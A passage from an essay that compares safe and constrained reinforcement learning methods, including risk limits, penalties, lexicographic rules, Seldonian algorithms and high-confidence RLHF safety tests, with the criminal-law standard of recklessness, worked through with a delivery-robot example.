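The rule matches the legal view in all four cases, but it can also allow unjustified risk. Suppose a second fast route gets the defibrillator there a moment sooner, for a reward of 1,001, with a 9% chance of breaking a leg. This route is within the tolerance, so a robot that maximises reward would take it, adding five percentage points of risk for one more unit of reward. The emergency justifies the risk on route B, but not the extra risk on the faster route. The fixed penalty avoids this mistake because it would subtract 3 units for the extra risk, which is more than the one unit gained.

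A related method, resilient constrained learning, relaxes a limit only as far as the benefit warrants. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies it to forecasting models and credits it to Hounie and colleagues (2023). The designer sets a starting limit and a penalty for relaxing it. The learner then relaxes the limit until going slightly further would add as much penalty as benefit.

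The delivery robot shows how this would work with harm. Suppose the starting budget is 0.5 and relaxing it by z carries a penalty of z² units of reward. Per unit of budget, the next small relaxation adds 2z to the penalty and gains λ in reward. The two are equal at z = 0.83, where λ is 5/3, so the budget rises to 1.33. If every delivery becomes twice as valuable, λ doubles, and the learner raises the budget to 2, where the robot takes route C every time. Unlike an ordinary Lagrangian method, this one compares λ with a penalty that a person has specified. The published use cited here is in forecasting, where a looser limit means larger errors. It is evidence that the calculation is practical, but only weak evidence of how well it would handle injuries.

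All rules of this kind are vulnerable to a faulty reward, because the agent treats an overstated reward as a real benefit that justifies more risk. If the reward for route C is wrongly given as 100, its extra reward over D is 93, which raises the tolerance to 0.93%, and the robot takes C.

A designer can reduce this vulnerability by setting a tolerance for each category of purpose, such as 0.01% for parcels, 5% for medical emergencies and zero for amusement, and having a person assign the category. An error in the reward then doesn't affect the tolerance, but assigning the wrong category still does. The designer also has to foresee every purpose that might justify a risk, just as a legislature would if it wrote exceptions to a fixed threshold.

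### Least risk among nearly equal policies

Another fix, lexicographic reinforcement learning, ranks the two objectives instead of weighing one against the other. If safety comes first, the agent picks the safest policy and uses reward only to choose between equally safe ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives objectives of this kind from axioms about rational preference, and states that the agent prefers even an infinitesimal gain in the first objective to a large gain in the second.

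Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms for learning such policies. In one family, the agent keeps separate estimates of the future safety and future reward of each action. In every state, it:

1. finds the action with the best safety estimate,
2. discards every action whose estimate is more than a small tolerance τ below it,
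3. takes the remaining action with the highest reward estimate.

The long-run loss of safety from using this tolerance is provably at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 100τ at γ = 0.99. This bound applies only to the policy that the agent eventually learns, so it does not limit the loss of safety during training.

Unlike a limit, a lexicographic rule doesn't require the designer to know how much safety is attainable. In the surgeon's case, an agent following the rule chooses the lower probability of death without a separate recovery rule. It also sends the parcel by route A and leaves the revolver alone, and a faulty reward cannot make it choose a less safe option. But it delivers the defibrillator too late, because it will not trade any safety for the patient's life unless the designer counts that life as part of safety. In real traffic it might not deliver anything. Geisslinger and colleagues note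 that a vehicle has to accept some risk of collision, or it becomes a "freezing robot" that never moves.

Reversing the order gives a more useful rule. The agent finds the highest reward available, then chooses the least risky option whose reward is within a set margin of it. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* uses a similar rule, in which the designer sets a minimum level of task success in advance and the agent minimises cost subject to that minimum. An untrained agent usually can't do the task at all, so the multiplier that enforces the minimum first pushes it towards higher reward, then settles at the balance between reward and cost.

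With a margin of 3, the delivery robot gives up the extra reward on route C and takes D. It still takes B when carrying the defibrillator, because every other route earns 1,000 units less. The fun of firing the revolver is within the margin, so nobody fires it however many chambers it has, and the surgeon still operates. The rule is good at excluding risks taken for trivial reasons. However, any benefit above the margin justifies any risk under the rule, so the robot would take a route that always killed someone if doing so earned 4 units more.

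The table compares the rules on the four cases and on a faulty reward:

| Rule | Parcel | Defibrillator | Revolver | Patient | Can a faulty reward cause unlimited risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1% alone | route C | late | fired | operation | no |
| Fixed penalty | route A | in time | not fired | operation | yes |
| Cap plus penalty | route A | late | not fired | operation | no |
| Tolerance that rises with reward | route D | in time | not fired | operation | yes |
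| Safety first, then reward | route A | late | not fired | operation | no |
| Least risk within 3 units of the best reward | route D | in time | not fired | operation | yes |

The matches depend on numbers chosen for the example. They show that a formula can express the legal verdict in these cases, but they don't show that a designer would have found the right numbers without knowing the verdict. In the table, every rule that delivers the defibrillator in time lets the reward raise the permitted risk, so it fails when the reward is badly wrong.

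A designer can avoid this problem by combining two of the repairs. A person sets the tolerance for each category of trip. Among the options within that tolerance, the agent then picks the least risky one whose reward is close to the highest. With the categories suggested earlier, the agent delivering the parcel avoids routes B and C even if C appears to offer a reward of 100, the defibrillator arrives in time, and nobody fires the revolver. The patient has no option within the 5% tolerance, so the agent follows the recovery rule and chooses the operation. Someone must still decide how much risk to accept for each purpose, and an urgent trip that nobody foresaw would probably fall under the tolerance for parcels.

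## Whether the limit applies to a policy or to a single act

A policy's violation probability is an average, so a policy can keep it low while taking large risks on particular occasions. Lu and Yi, for example, average over the starting states, the random events in the environment and the policy's own random choices. Expected cost is the same kind of average in the definitions that Wachi and colleagues survey.

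Criminal courts judge what one person did on one occasion, in the circumstances the person knew about. In *Hall*, the Colorado Supreme Court gave the example of driving a truck with failing brakes on a highway. A court may not describe that conduct simply as "driving a truck". A driver who knows the brakes are failing cannot rely on the fact that most truck journeys are safe.

### Empty streets and school days

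Suppose the delivery robot takes the same street every day. On 90% of days the street is empty and the probability of a violation is 0.1%. On the other 10%, children are walking to school and the probability is 9.1%. The overall figure is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%

The policy meets a 1% chance constraint exactly, although 91% of its violations happen on school days. A human driver who knew the children were there could hardly defend a 9.1% risk of seriously injuring one by pointing out that the street is usually empty.

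The rarer school days are, the more danger the limit allows on each of them. If they make up a share p of all days, the permitted risk on a school day is

(1% − (1 − p) × 0.1%) / p

This is 9.1% when p is 10% and 18.1% when p is 5%. If fewer than one day in 111 is a school day, the robot could cause a violation on every school day and still meet the limit.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) illustrates the same effect with a lottery. A person wants to enjoy life as much as possible while keeping the expected share of time spent broke at or below 30%. A person who doesn't win cannot buy a yacht without breaking the limit. But if the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan under the limit is to squander the money after a win, because winning is so unlikely that whatever happens afterwards barely affects the average.

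Maximising reward makes such concentrations of risk more likely, because the policy with the highest reward takes its permitted risk wherever each unit of risk brings the most reward, which may be outside a school, for example.

### Route E and the coin flip

Now add a fifth route, E, which earns 12 and has a 20% chance of breaking someone's leg, at a cost of 20. If the robot has to pick one route under the 1% chance constraint, it still takes C, which has a violation probability of 0.5%. That leaves half the tolerance unused. If the robot may randomise, it sends a share x of its trips by E:

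0.5% × (1 − x) + 20% × x = 1%, so x = 1/39

Taking E on one trip in 39 raises the average reward from 10 to 10.05 and doubles the violation probability. Taking E instead of C on five trips adds ten units of reward and, on average, one broken leg.

Suppose a human courier spins a wheel with 39 slots before each trip and takes route E when it stops on one particular slot. When it does, the courier knows before setting out that this trip has a 20% chance of breaking someone's leg, in return for slightly higher pay. A court that looks at the specific conduct would probably judge the risk of that trip rather than the risk before the spin.

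Recklessness depends on what the courier knew when setting out, and the spin did not make route E any safer, so a test for recklessness should count the risk after the spin. There is still some reason to count it before the spin, because a bystander on route E who doesn't know the result faces a risk of about 0.5%, and a regulator who wants to limit the number of injuries has no reason to care how the courier picked the route.

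### Why coin flips can be optimal

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied policies that work like the courier's wheel. In each state, a flipping-based policy has two candidate actions, a₁ and a₂, and takes the first with probability w. Both the actions and the probability can differ from state to state. Under a joint chance constraint on the next T steps, they proved that some flipping-based policy is optimal if the problem meets certain continuity conditions. In each state, it solves this problem:

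maximise w × Q(a₁) + (1 − w) × Q(a₂)
subject to w × P(a₁) + (1 − w) × P(a₂) ≥ 1 − δ

Q(a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a now and follows the optimal policy afterwards. P(a) is the probability that it then stays safe for the next T steps.

A graph with risk on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis shows why two actions are enough. Each action is a point on the graph. A coin flip between two actions gives a point on the straight line between them, and mixtures of more actions fill the area that the points enclose. The highest reward for a given risk lies on the upper edge of this area, where every point is either a single action or a mixture of two. For the delivery robot with a tolerance of 1%, the relevant part of the edge is the line from C to E.

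When the risk limit is zero, the agent never needs to randomize between two actions. A mixture of them has zero risk only if both actions have zero risk, and in that case the agent can take the better one.

Shen and colleagues tested the idea by steering a point towards a goal past several dangerous regions. With a violation probability of 17%, the best deterministic policy they found took a detour and earned an average reward of 0.87. The flipping-based policy earned 1.83 by sometimes cutting through the gap between the dangerous regions and offsetting the added risk with a wider detour the rest of the time. Once the tolerance exceeded about 22%, the deterministic policy could use the gap on every run, and the flipping-based policy lost its advantage.

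They also mixed policies trained with CPO and with its projection-based successor in Safety Gym. Mixing raised the reward only over ranges of the cost limit where reward grew at an increasing rate as the limit was relaxed. They calculated the mixing odds as if the agent draws one policy for a whole run, but in their published procedure it draws again at every step. The two ways of drawing can lead to different violation probabilities, as the earlier example of two crowded shortcuts showed, so the proof that the mixture is optimal does not fully cover the published procedure.

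The main version of the constraint must hold in every safe state, not just on average over starting states. If the state includes whether children are on the street, the constraint excludes the 9.1% risk on school days. It still allows route E, because it measures the risk before the coin flip.

If the limit applies in every state, the optimal policy may also choose at random between actions in every state. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with M limits on averages, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation. A single limit on an average therefore requires a random choice between two actions in at most one state.

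A designer can forbid randomisation. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, but McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an efficient algorithm for finding a near-optimal one under several kinds of limit, including limits on expected cost. A ban on randomisation prevents the robot from mixing C and E, but it does not solve the problem of the school days, when the robot follows the same deterministic rule as on any other day.

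### Small risks over many trips

A limit on each trip can also allow a large total risk. If every trip has a 1% chance of a violation and the trips are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 100 trips is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

To keep the total risk at 1%, the designer must limit the risk of each trip to about 0.01%. By the union bound, this limit is enough even if the trips are not independent.

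A 1% risk limit means little until the designer says what period it covers. The humanoid robot in the Caltech experiments made 50 decisions per second. A 1% limit on each decision would allow the chance of at least one violation to exceed 99% within ten seconds.

A limit on the total has the opposite weakness, because the robot can use up the tolerance on a few trips. With a tolerance of 1% for 100 trips, it could take route C on two of them, as in the earlier shift of seven deliveries. Each of those two trips would be 50 times as risky as if the robot spread the tolerance evenly.

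The limit in Shen and colleagues' main result covers the next T steps and restarts at each step, so risk can build up over the agent's lifetime. They chose a finite period because no policy can guarantee a fixed probability of safety forever if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

### Why an agent may abandon its own plan

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best plan remains the best in every situation it leads to. This property, called Bellman's principle of optimality, lets an agent recalculate its plan at any time without contradicting its earlier plan. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that this principle can fail when there is a limit on an average.

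In his example, which Chong and colleagues reproduce, the expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. With probability one half, the agent enters a loop in which it has no choices, earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where it chooses between two actions. Action a earns $10 per step and leads to few enough bad states to keep the expected share within the limit. Action b earns $20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time.

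Before the agent starts, a plan to take b has an expected share of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is too high, so the best plan is to take a. But if the agent reaches y and recalculates, it can no longer enter the loop, and b's share of 10% is within the limit. It then switches to b, which gives twice the reward. An agent that always recalculates in y breaks the original limit on average, even though each plan satisfied the limit when the agent made it.

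Chong and colleagues show that the original plan is still optimal in y if the limit there is stricter:

(12.5% − 0.5 × 20%) / 0.5 = 5%

The possibility of entering the loop has used up the other 7.5 percentage points. This restores a form of Bellman's principle, but the agent must now give up reward because of a danger it has already escaped. The legal test instead depends on the risk of the conduct in the circumstances as the person knew them at the time.

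Haviv proposes applying the limit to every run instead of to the average. In the lottery example, this prevents the winner from squandering the money. In his own example, however, no policy can satisfy this limit, because the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states whenever it enters the loop. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. The loop then doesn't count, and b is the best choice both before the start and in y. Their limit is also closer to the law, because prosecutors must show that the defendant's conduct created the risk.

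### A limit in every situation

To rule out concentrated risks, the designer can apply the limit in every situation h that the agent can reach, and to every action a that it might take there:

P(a violation from now on | h, a) ≤ δ

The situation h includes everything the agent has observed so far. The limit applies to each action separately, so the agent must satisfy it after any coin flip. With δ = 1%, the robot may not use the street on school days or take route E at all. The overall violation probability is then at most 1%, because it is an average of probabilities that are each at most 1%.

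The table behind Lu and Yi's certificate already contains most of the numbers a designer would need, but their method compares only the average over starting states with the tolerance. A designer could instead check the tolerance against every entry that the agent can reach before a violation.

This limit counts only future risk, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of changing plans. Suppose a robot could make two trips, each with a risk of 0.8%. The two risks add up to 1.6%, which is over the limit, so the robot plans to make only the first trip. After it completes that trip safely, the second trip's risk is within the limit on its own, so a robot that recalculates makes that trip too. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) avoids such reversals by adding cost limits that depend on the agent's history. The paper deals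 with limits on expected cost for agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. With the added limits, the best policies obey Bellman's principle and the agent never needs to choose at random.

The designer also needs a rule for situations in which no action meets the limit. Suppose the robot's brakes fail on 0.5% of trips, and every manoeuvre then has a 30% chance of causing a violation. The risk of the whole trip is only 0.15%, but a limit applied strictly in every reachable situation would forbid the trip. A sensible exception would let the robot choose the least risky manoeuvre after a failure, but count that danger when deciding whether to start the trip. The law seems to draw a similar distinction. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is hardly reckless for steering towards the emptiest part of the road, but the Colorado court cited an earlier case in which driving a truck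 without adequate brakes was reckless.

Whether an agent meets the limit depends on what information it has. If the designer removes the school calendar and the camera image from the robot's state, the robot can't distinguish school days from other days. Given the remaining information, the risk is 1% every day, so the robot meets the limit even though it endangers the same children.

### How much reward the stricter limit costs

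The table compares a 1% limit on average risk with a 1% limit on the risk of every action. In the school street example, a trip along the street earns 10, while a detour on school days earns 6 and carries a 0.1% risk. In the defibrillator example, every call is an emergency and arriving in time earns 1,000.

| Example | Reward, limit on the average | Reward, limit on every action | Violations, limit on the average | Violations, limit on every action |
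|---|---|---|---|---|
| School street | 10 | 9.6 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Routes A to E | 10.05 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Defibrillator by route B | 250 | 0 | 1% | 0 |

In the first two examples, the stricter limit prevents at least half of the violations and reduces the reward only slightly. In the third, it eliminates the reward because the robot can no longer reach even a quarter of its patients in time. A limit on every action is therefore harder to defend when the tolerance does not depend on the purpose of the trip.

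An early method that checked the branches of a plan separately came from Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*. They had in mind a vehicle that explores the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa, where the most interesting samples may lie close to obstacles. An ordinary chance constraint makes planning slow for such a vehicle, because how much risk it may take on one branch depends on what it would do on all the others. Their method, Vulcan, works roughly as follows:

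1. It explores possible sequences of states and actions, concentrating on those that look rewarding.
2. When it reaches the end of a sequence, it applies a test that does not require knowing the rest of the plan.
3. If the sequence fails, it deletes the last action and continues as if that action had never been available.
4. It builds a plan in which every safe sequence passes the test, which guarantees that the whole plan meets the chance constraint.

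The test is stricter than necessary, so the method can miss the best plan. In problems small enough to find the best plan, the average loss was a few percent of the reward. Ayton and Williams report that Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that examine every state, and took three minutes to find a plan for a problem with more than 10 trillion states.

The paper uses deterministic plans because randomised ones are hard to carry out reliably, especially with several agents, and are harder to interpret and repeat. The method also lets the tolerance rise with the expected reward of the whole plan. The test is designed to keep the plan within the overall limit and speed up the search, not to cap the risk of each action. The results are therefore good evidence that checking a plan in pieces is practical, but weaker evidence about the drawbacks of a cap on every action.

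### Two permitted acts that fail together

Limits on single acts raise a separate difficulty, which philosophers have studied in absolute moral rules. An absolutist theory might forbid intentionally killing an innocent person, however much good it would do, but people are often unsure whether an act would break such a rule. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can still guide people who are allowed to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. This allowance is a threshold, much like a tolerance of 1%.

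Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting the skier is the only way to save them, but nobody knows for sure whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose the theory permits the shot if the probability that the skier is innocent is at most 5%. Now suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot passes the test. But the probability that at least one of the two is innocent is

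1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%

Shooting both therefore fails the test, even though each shot is permitted on its own. If, under the theory, one also ought to save each group, the theory violates agglomeration, the principle that a person who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that the threshold applies to each case separately. On this view, the theory protects individuals, so if the evidence against each skier is strong enough to justify shooting that skier, as it is here, the pair has no further claim of its own. Similarly, a court system that convicts people only on strong evidence will still punish some innocent people over the years, but this doesn't make the individual convictions wrong.

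The reply is persuasive when different people bear the risks. If a surgeon performs 100 operations, each for a good reason and with a 1% risk of death, at least one patient will probably die, but that doesn't make any of the operations reckless. The reply is less persuasive when one person bears all the risks. A pedestrian who meets the robot 100 times, with a 1% chance of injury each time, has a 63% chance of being hurt at least once. A theory that protects individuals should take that combined risk into account.

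Another response is to apply the threshold to everything a person does, but then even careful people would eventually exceed it. A driver who has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring someone on each trip would reach a lifetime limit of 1% after about 1,000 trips, and would have to give up driving. Adding up risks would also make it harder to distinguish recklessness from knowledge in law. A large haulage company with careful drivers is practically certain that one of them will eventually injure someone, but it would be strange to treat the company as having injured that person knowingly.

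Weighing harms against benefits avoids the problem if both can be added up across acts. If the benefit of each act outweighs its expected harm, the combined benefit outweighs the combined harm, so two acts that are justified separately are also justified together. The fixed penalty in reinforcement learning has this property. An absolutist can't accept this solution, though, because it would allow a large enough benefit to justify killing an innocent person.

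Under the legal test, a court weighs a risk to decide whether it was justified, but the requirement that the risk be substantial works like a threshold. One shot from the thousand-chamber revolver carries a 0.1% risk of death, which might fall below that threshold. If someone fires 100 times, spinning the cylinder before each shot, the risk is 9.5%. A court could treat the 100 shots as a single piece of conduct, just as the Colorado court considered Hall's whole uncontrolled descent rather than each bump. But the result then depends on where one piece of conduct ends and the next begins.

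A robot's designer can limit both the risk of a single act and the total risk over many. The limits might be 0.05% for each trip and 1% for every 100 trips. After about 20 trips at the maximum risk, the robot would have to take harmless routes for the rest of the 100. It might therefore refuse a route in the evening that it would have taken in the morning, even if the danger was the same. That would be an odd way to judge a person morally, but it seems acceptable as a safety rule for a delivery robot, since most parcels can take a slower route.

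## Estimated probabilities and conscious disregard of risk

The delivery robot example assumes that the risks are known. A real designer has to estimate them from a limited number of trials and may get them wrong. Estimates also matter for the legal comparison, because a person is reckless only if he or she was aware of the risk. When software acts, whether or not it has calculated the risk, it is not obvious who was aware of that risk.

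### The tolerance and the confidence error

The tolerance δ limits how often a policy may cause a violation. The confidence error ζ is the probability that a statistical guarantee about the policy is wrong because the trials behind it went unusually well by chance. If a designer claims with 95% confidence that a robot causes a violation on at most 1% of trips, δ is 1% and ζ is 5%. Petsagkourakis and colleagues let the user of their chemical process controller choose the two numbers separately.

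The simplest guarantee comes from trials without any violations. If a policy's violation probability is p and the trials are independent, the policy gets through n trials without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. A policy whose p is above δ passes with probability less than (1 − δ)^n. To keep the chance of accepting such a policy at or below ζ, the designer needs

(1 − δ)^n ≤ ζ, so n ≥ ln ζ / ln(1 − δ)

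| Violation probability at most | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly 3/δ, where δ is the risk tolerance. Making the tolerance ten times as strict therefore requires ten times as many trials, whereas raising the confidence to 99% requires only about 50% more. A tolerance of one in a million requires about 3 million trials, and a robot that makes 50 trips a day would need 164 years to complete that many.

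If one violation occurs, the designer needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the 1% bound. Petsagkourakis and colleagues use the general form of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson bound, which works for any number of violations.

A policy can be within the risk limit and still fail the test. Route C is within a 1% tolerance, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trips without a death. To pass 95% of the time, a policy needs a violation probability of about 0.017%, a sixtieth of the limit. The designer also has to run the trials where failures can't hurt anyone, since 299 real trips along route C would kill 1.5 people on average.

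Testing several candidate policies weakens the guarantee. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies, each with a violation probability just above 1%, on 299 fresh trials each. Each policy has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Dividing the confidence error by the number of candidates corrects for this, but with 20 candidates it doubles the trials per policy to 597. Lu and Yi's certificate doesn't need this correction because it covers all the policies at once.

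### What a 95% guarantee is worth

A 1% bound with 95% confidence does not mean that the risk of a violation is at most 1%. The guarantee may be wrong with probability 5%, and it puts no limit on how dangerous the policy is in that case. Counting both the luck of the trials and the luck of the next run, the guarantee implies only that

P(violation) ≤ 95% × 1% + 5% × 100% = 5.95%

To get an overall figure of 1%, the designer could set both δ and ζ to 0.5%, which takes about 1,060 failure-free trials.

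The 6% figure applies to someone who knows only the bound and its confidence level. Someone who knows how the test worked can calculate a lower figure, because a policy that always causes a violation would fail on the first trial. The probability that a policy passes 299 trials and then causes a violation on the next run is p × (1 − p)^299, which is at most about 0.12% for any p. More complicated guarantees don't always allow such a calculation, so when a designer reports a small δ with a larger ζ, most of the risk may come from ζ.

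### Methods that may return no policy

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, described how to build a confidence requirement into the learning algorithm itself. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. With probability at least 1 − ζ over the data it learns from, the algorithm must not return a policy that exceeds the limit on harm. A typical version works as follows:

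1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Use the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's harm.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The algorithm chooses the candidate without using the second part of the data, so a policy that only fits chance features of the first part gains no advantage in the test. Under the guarantee, "no solution found" counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returned a policy would satisfy it. In practice, the designer needs enough data and a safe fallback.

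In the medical example, the fallback was the patient's existing treatment. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and too much can lower blood sugar enough to cause confusion, coma or death. The algorithm adjusted the dosing rule using data from simulated days under the existing rule. It could return a new rule only with high confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common.

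In 200 simulated trials, the algorithm never returned a rule that made low blood sugar more common, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm that penalised low blood sugar but had no safety test often proposed rules that made it more common. This is good evidence that a separate test catches errors that a penalty misses. However, the limit is relative to the old rule, so the new rule may do as much harm as the old one. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle, not as a treatment.

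They also want to move the burden of ensuring safety from the user to the algorithm's designer. A doctor who uses the algorithm has to be able to recognise harm in a patient's record, but doesn't have to know how often each dosing rule causes it. The method doesn't protect against kinds of harm the user never considered.

### A safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this approach to language models. Like Safe RLHF, their method limits the expected cost of the language model's answers, as scored by a cost model. It adds two safeguards:

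- During training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit. This margin compensates for the many times that training evaluates the model on the same data, which can make the model look safer than it is.
- After training, the method calculates an upper bound on the average cost for a separate set of prompts. If the bound exceeds the limit, it returns no model.

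The main test of the guarantee used a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training prompts and a confidence error of 10%. In 30 trials, every candidate passed the safety test and stayed within the limit on a large separate dataset. By the formula above, 30 successes support a failure rate of at most 9.5% with 95% confidence, so there were just enough trials to support the claimed 10%. That calculation assumes independent trials, but the researchers drew their training sets repeatedly from the same data. Because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment did not show whether the safety test would reject an unsafe one.

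A second experiment, with Llama 3.2-3B, compared the new method with Safe RLHF at five increasingly strict limits. It used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five. With only one run at each limit, this is weak evidence about how often either method fails.

The guarantee covers average cost, not the frequency of harmful answers. In the comparison with Safe RLHF, the cost model rated 97% to 99% of the new method's answers as safe. The other 1% to 3% exceeded its threshold for harm, but harmless answers kept the average low.

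The usual version of the safety test is also unreliable when harm is rare and severe. It uses Student's t-test, which calculates an upper bound on the expected cost by adding a multiple of the sample's standard deviation to its average, on the assumption that this average follows a normal distribution. Suppose a designer applies it to 100 trips along route C. In 61% of such tests nobody dies, so every cost is 0 and the upper bound is also 0, although the true expected cost is 2. Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known maximum cost. With a maximum of 400, however, it would take about 240,000 trips without any cost to certify an expected cost of at most 1.

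### When deployment differs from the test

These calculations assume that the trials resemble the conditions in which the policy will operate. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the mix of prompts stays the same after deployment. They point out that the mix may change, because harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

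Suppose a designer tests the delivery robot on the school street during the holidays, when the risk is 0.1% a day. The robot has a 74% chance of getting through 299 days without a violation, and the resulting 1% bound is valid for holidays. On school days the risk is 9.1%, and no number of holiday trials would reveal it.

If a share d of the situations after deployment are of a kind that the test did not cover, and nothing is known about the policy's behaviour in them, the bound rises from δ to

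(1 − d) × δ + d

With δ = 1% and d = 2%, the new bound is about 3%. More trials can reduce the first term but not the second. If the policy keeps learning after deployment, the designer also has to repeat the test, because the guarantee applies only to the policy that passed.

### The size of a risk and awareness of it

Criminal courts also separate the size of a risk from a person's awareness of it. Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, argues that the Model Penal Code measures risk only from the circumstances the person knew about, so mistaken beliefs don't change the measured risk, though whether the person was culpable is a separate question. The measurement cannot include every fact, because any harm that happened would then have had a probability of 1.

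In one of Johnson's examples, a Texas woman left her two children with her boyfriend, whose home had no utilities and who often used candles for light. The children died in a fire. The jury found her reckless, but the state's highest criminal court ordered an acquittal. The court measured the probability and magnitude of the harm objectively, and separately required that a defendant actually be aware of the risk.

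For machines, this distinction prevents a poor estimate from making a risk look small. Suppose a robot detects children on the school street, but its planning software leaves them out and estimates the risk at 0.1%. The known circumstances include the children, so the risk is still 9.1%. The low estimate matters only to whether the robot was aware of that risk.

What the robot knows is harder to determine if its camera recorded the children but its image software failed to recognise them. Johnson holds that knowledge requires at least a true and justified belief, and a stored image that no program has interpreted is hardly a belief. The developer, however, may know how often the software misses children.

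### Planners and trained networks

A planner that calculates a 0.5% chance of death on route C and then takes that route has an estimate of the risk when it chooses. It may first have checked that 0.5% is below a 1% limit, but this does not rule out recklessness, because a person who considers a risk and decides to take it can also be reckless. Whether a calculation can amount to conscious awareness is an open question, but the planner at least contains the information that awareness would require.

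An algorithm's records could be better evidence than courts usually have. Ashton quotes a judge who told a jury that nobody can take the top off a man's head and look into his mind, but investigators with access to an algorithm's internal workings can examine its probability estimates directly.

A trained network may contain no estimate of the probability of harm. Ashton notes that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns what to do without building a model of its surroundings, may not explicitly predict the results of its actions. Many training methods use a second network to estimate future cost, but the finished policy can run without it. A policy trained under a 1% chance constraint may therefore avoid dangerous routes without calculating their danger. If it takes one anyway, there may be no record of a risk that it disregarded.

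Ashton's own definitions cover several forms of intent but not recklessness. According to his definition of direct intent, an agent intends a result if:

- it could have acted otherwise,
- it can observe or infer the result,
- by its own estimate, the action could cause the result,
- it either aims at the result or had an alternative that was less likely to cause it.

The first three conditions come close to a test of awareness, and a planner can meet them. The fourth is too broad to separate recklessness from intent. A robot that takes route C has safer alternatives, so it meets the second half of the condition and, if the condition is read literally, intends to kill someone. On the same reading, any driver who could have stayed at home also intends to kill someone. Ashton acknowledges that the condition needs care, and that a vehicle that always minimised bad outcomes might never leave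 the garage.

Without the fourth condition, the definition of awareness would be usable for planners but not for networks without estimates. It would also not cover whether the risk was unreasonable.

### Developers who know the risk

When the network contains no estimate, its developer is the more promising place to look for awareness. Clatterbuck and colleagues write that AI agents with reckless attitudes to risk can expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. They define an attitude to risk as a disposition to choose in a certain way when outcomes are uncertain. In their example, Nate and Kate both value a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate goes to the mediocre one, where she is certain to get in.

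Others can hold a developer responsible for choosing an agent's attitude to risk. But that attitude is separate from what the agent or the developer believes about the odds, so it does not supply the missing awareness of risk. For example, a developer could make a robot cautious while knowing from tests that its brakes often fail, or make it bold in the honest but mistaken belief that it will never operate near people.

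In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) defines corporate recklessness in terms of test results. Perrier proposes that companies keep a validation certificate for each AI system, with its average running time and high-confidence upper bounds on its error rates. Under this definition, a company is reckless if it uses a system despite a certificate showing that the system is dangerously unreliable. For example, a car company might deploy a perception system in snow after testing it on real data only in sunny weather, even though simulations of winter conditions showed a high error rate.

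In that example, the company has evidence of a specific danger and goes ahead, which is close to the legal idea of conscious disregard. The formula is less convincing. Perrier scores a system by

1/(1 + T/τ) × (1 − U)

where T is its average running time, τ is a reference time and U is the upper bound on its total error rate. A low score counts as evidence of recklessness. A system that never made an error but took nine times the reference time would score at most 0.1, while a nearly instant system that missed 5% of pedestrians could score 0.95. The formula does not include how serious an error would be or what the system is for. Perrier allows the required score to depend on the context, but does not explain how to set it.

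A high error bound can also mean that the company ran too few tests. After 100 trials without an error, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the methods Perrier suggests, gives an upper bound of about 12% at 95% confidence. The company then knows that its evidence cannot rule out a 12% error rate, which is different from knowing that the system fails 12% of the time. A court would probably want to know which of these the company knew.

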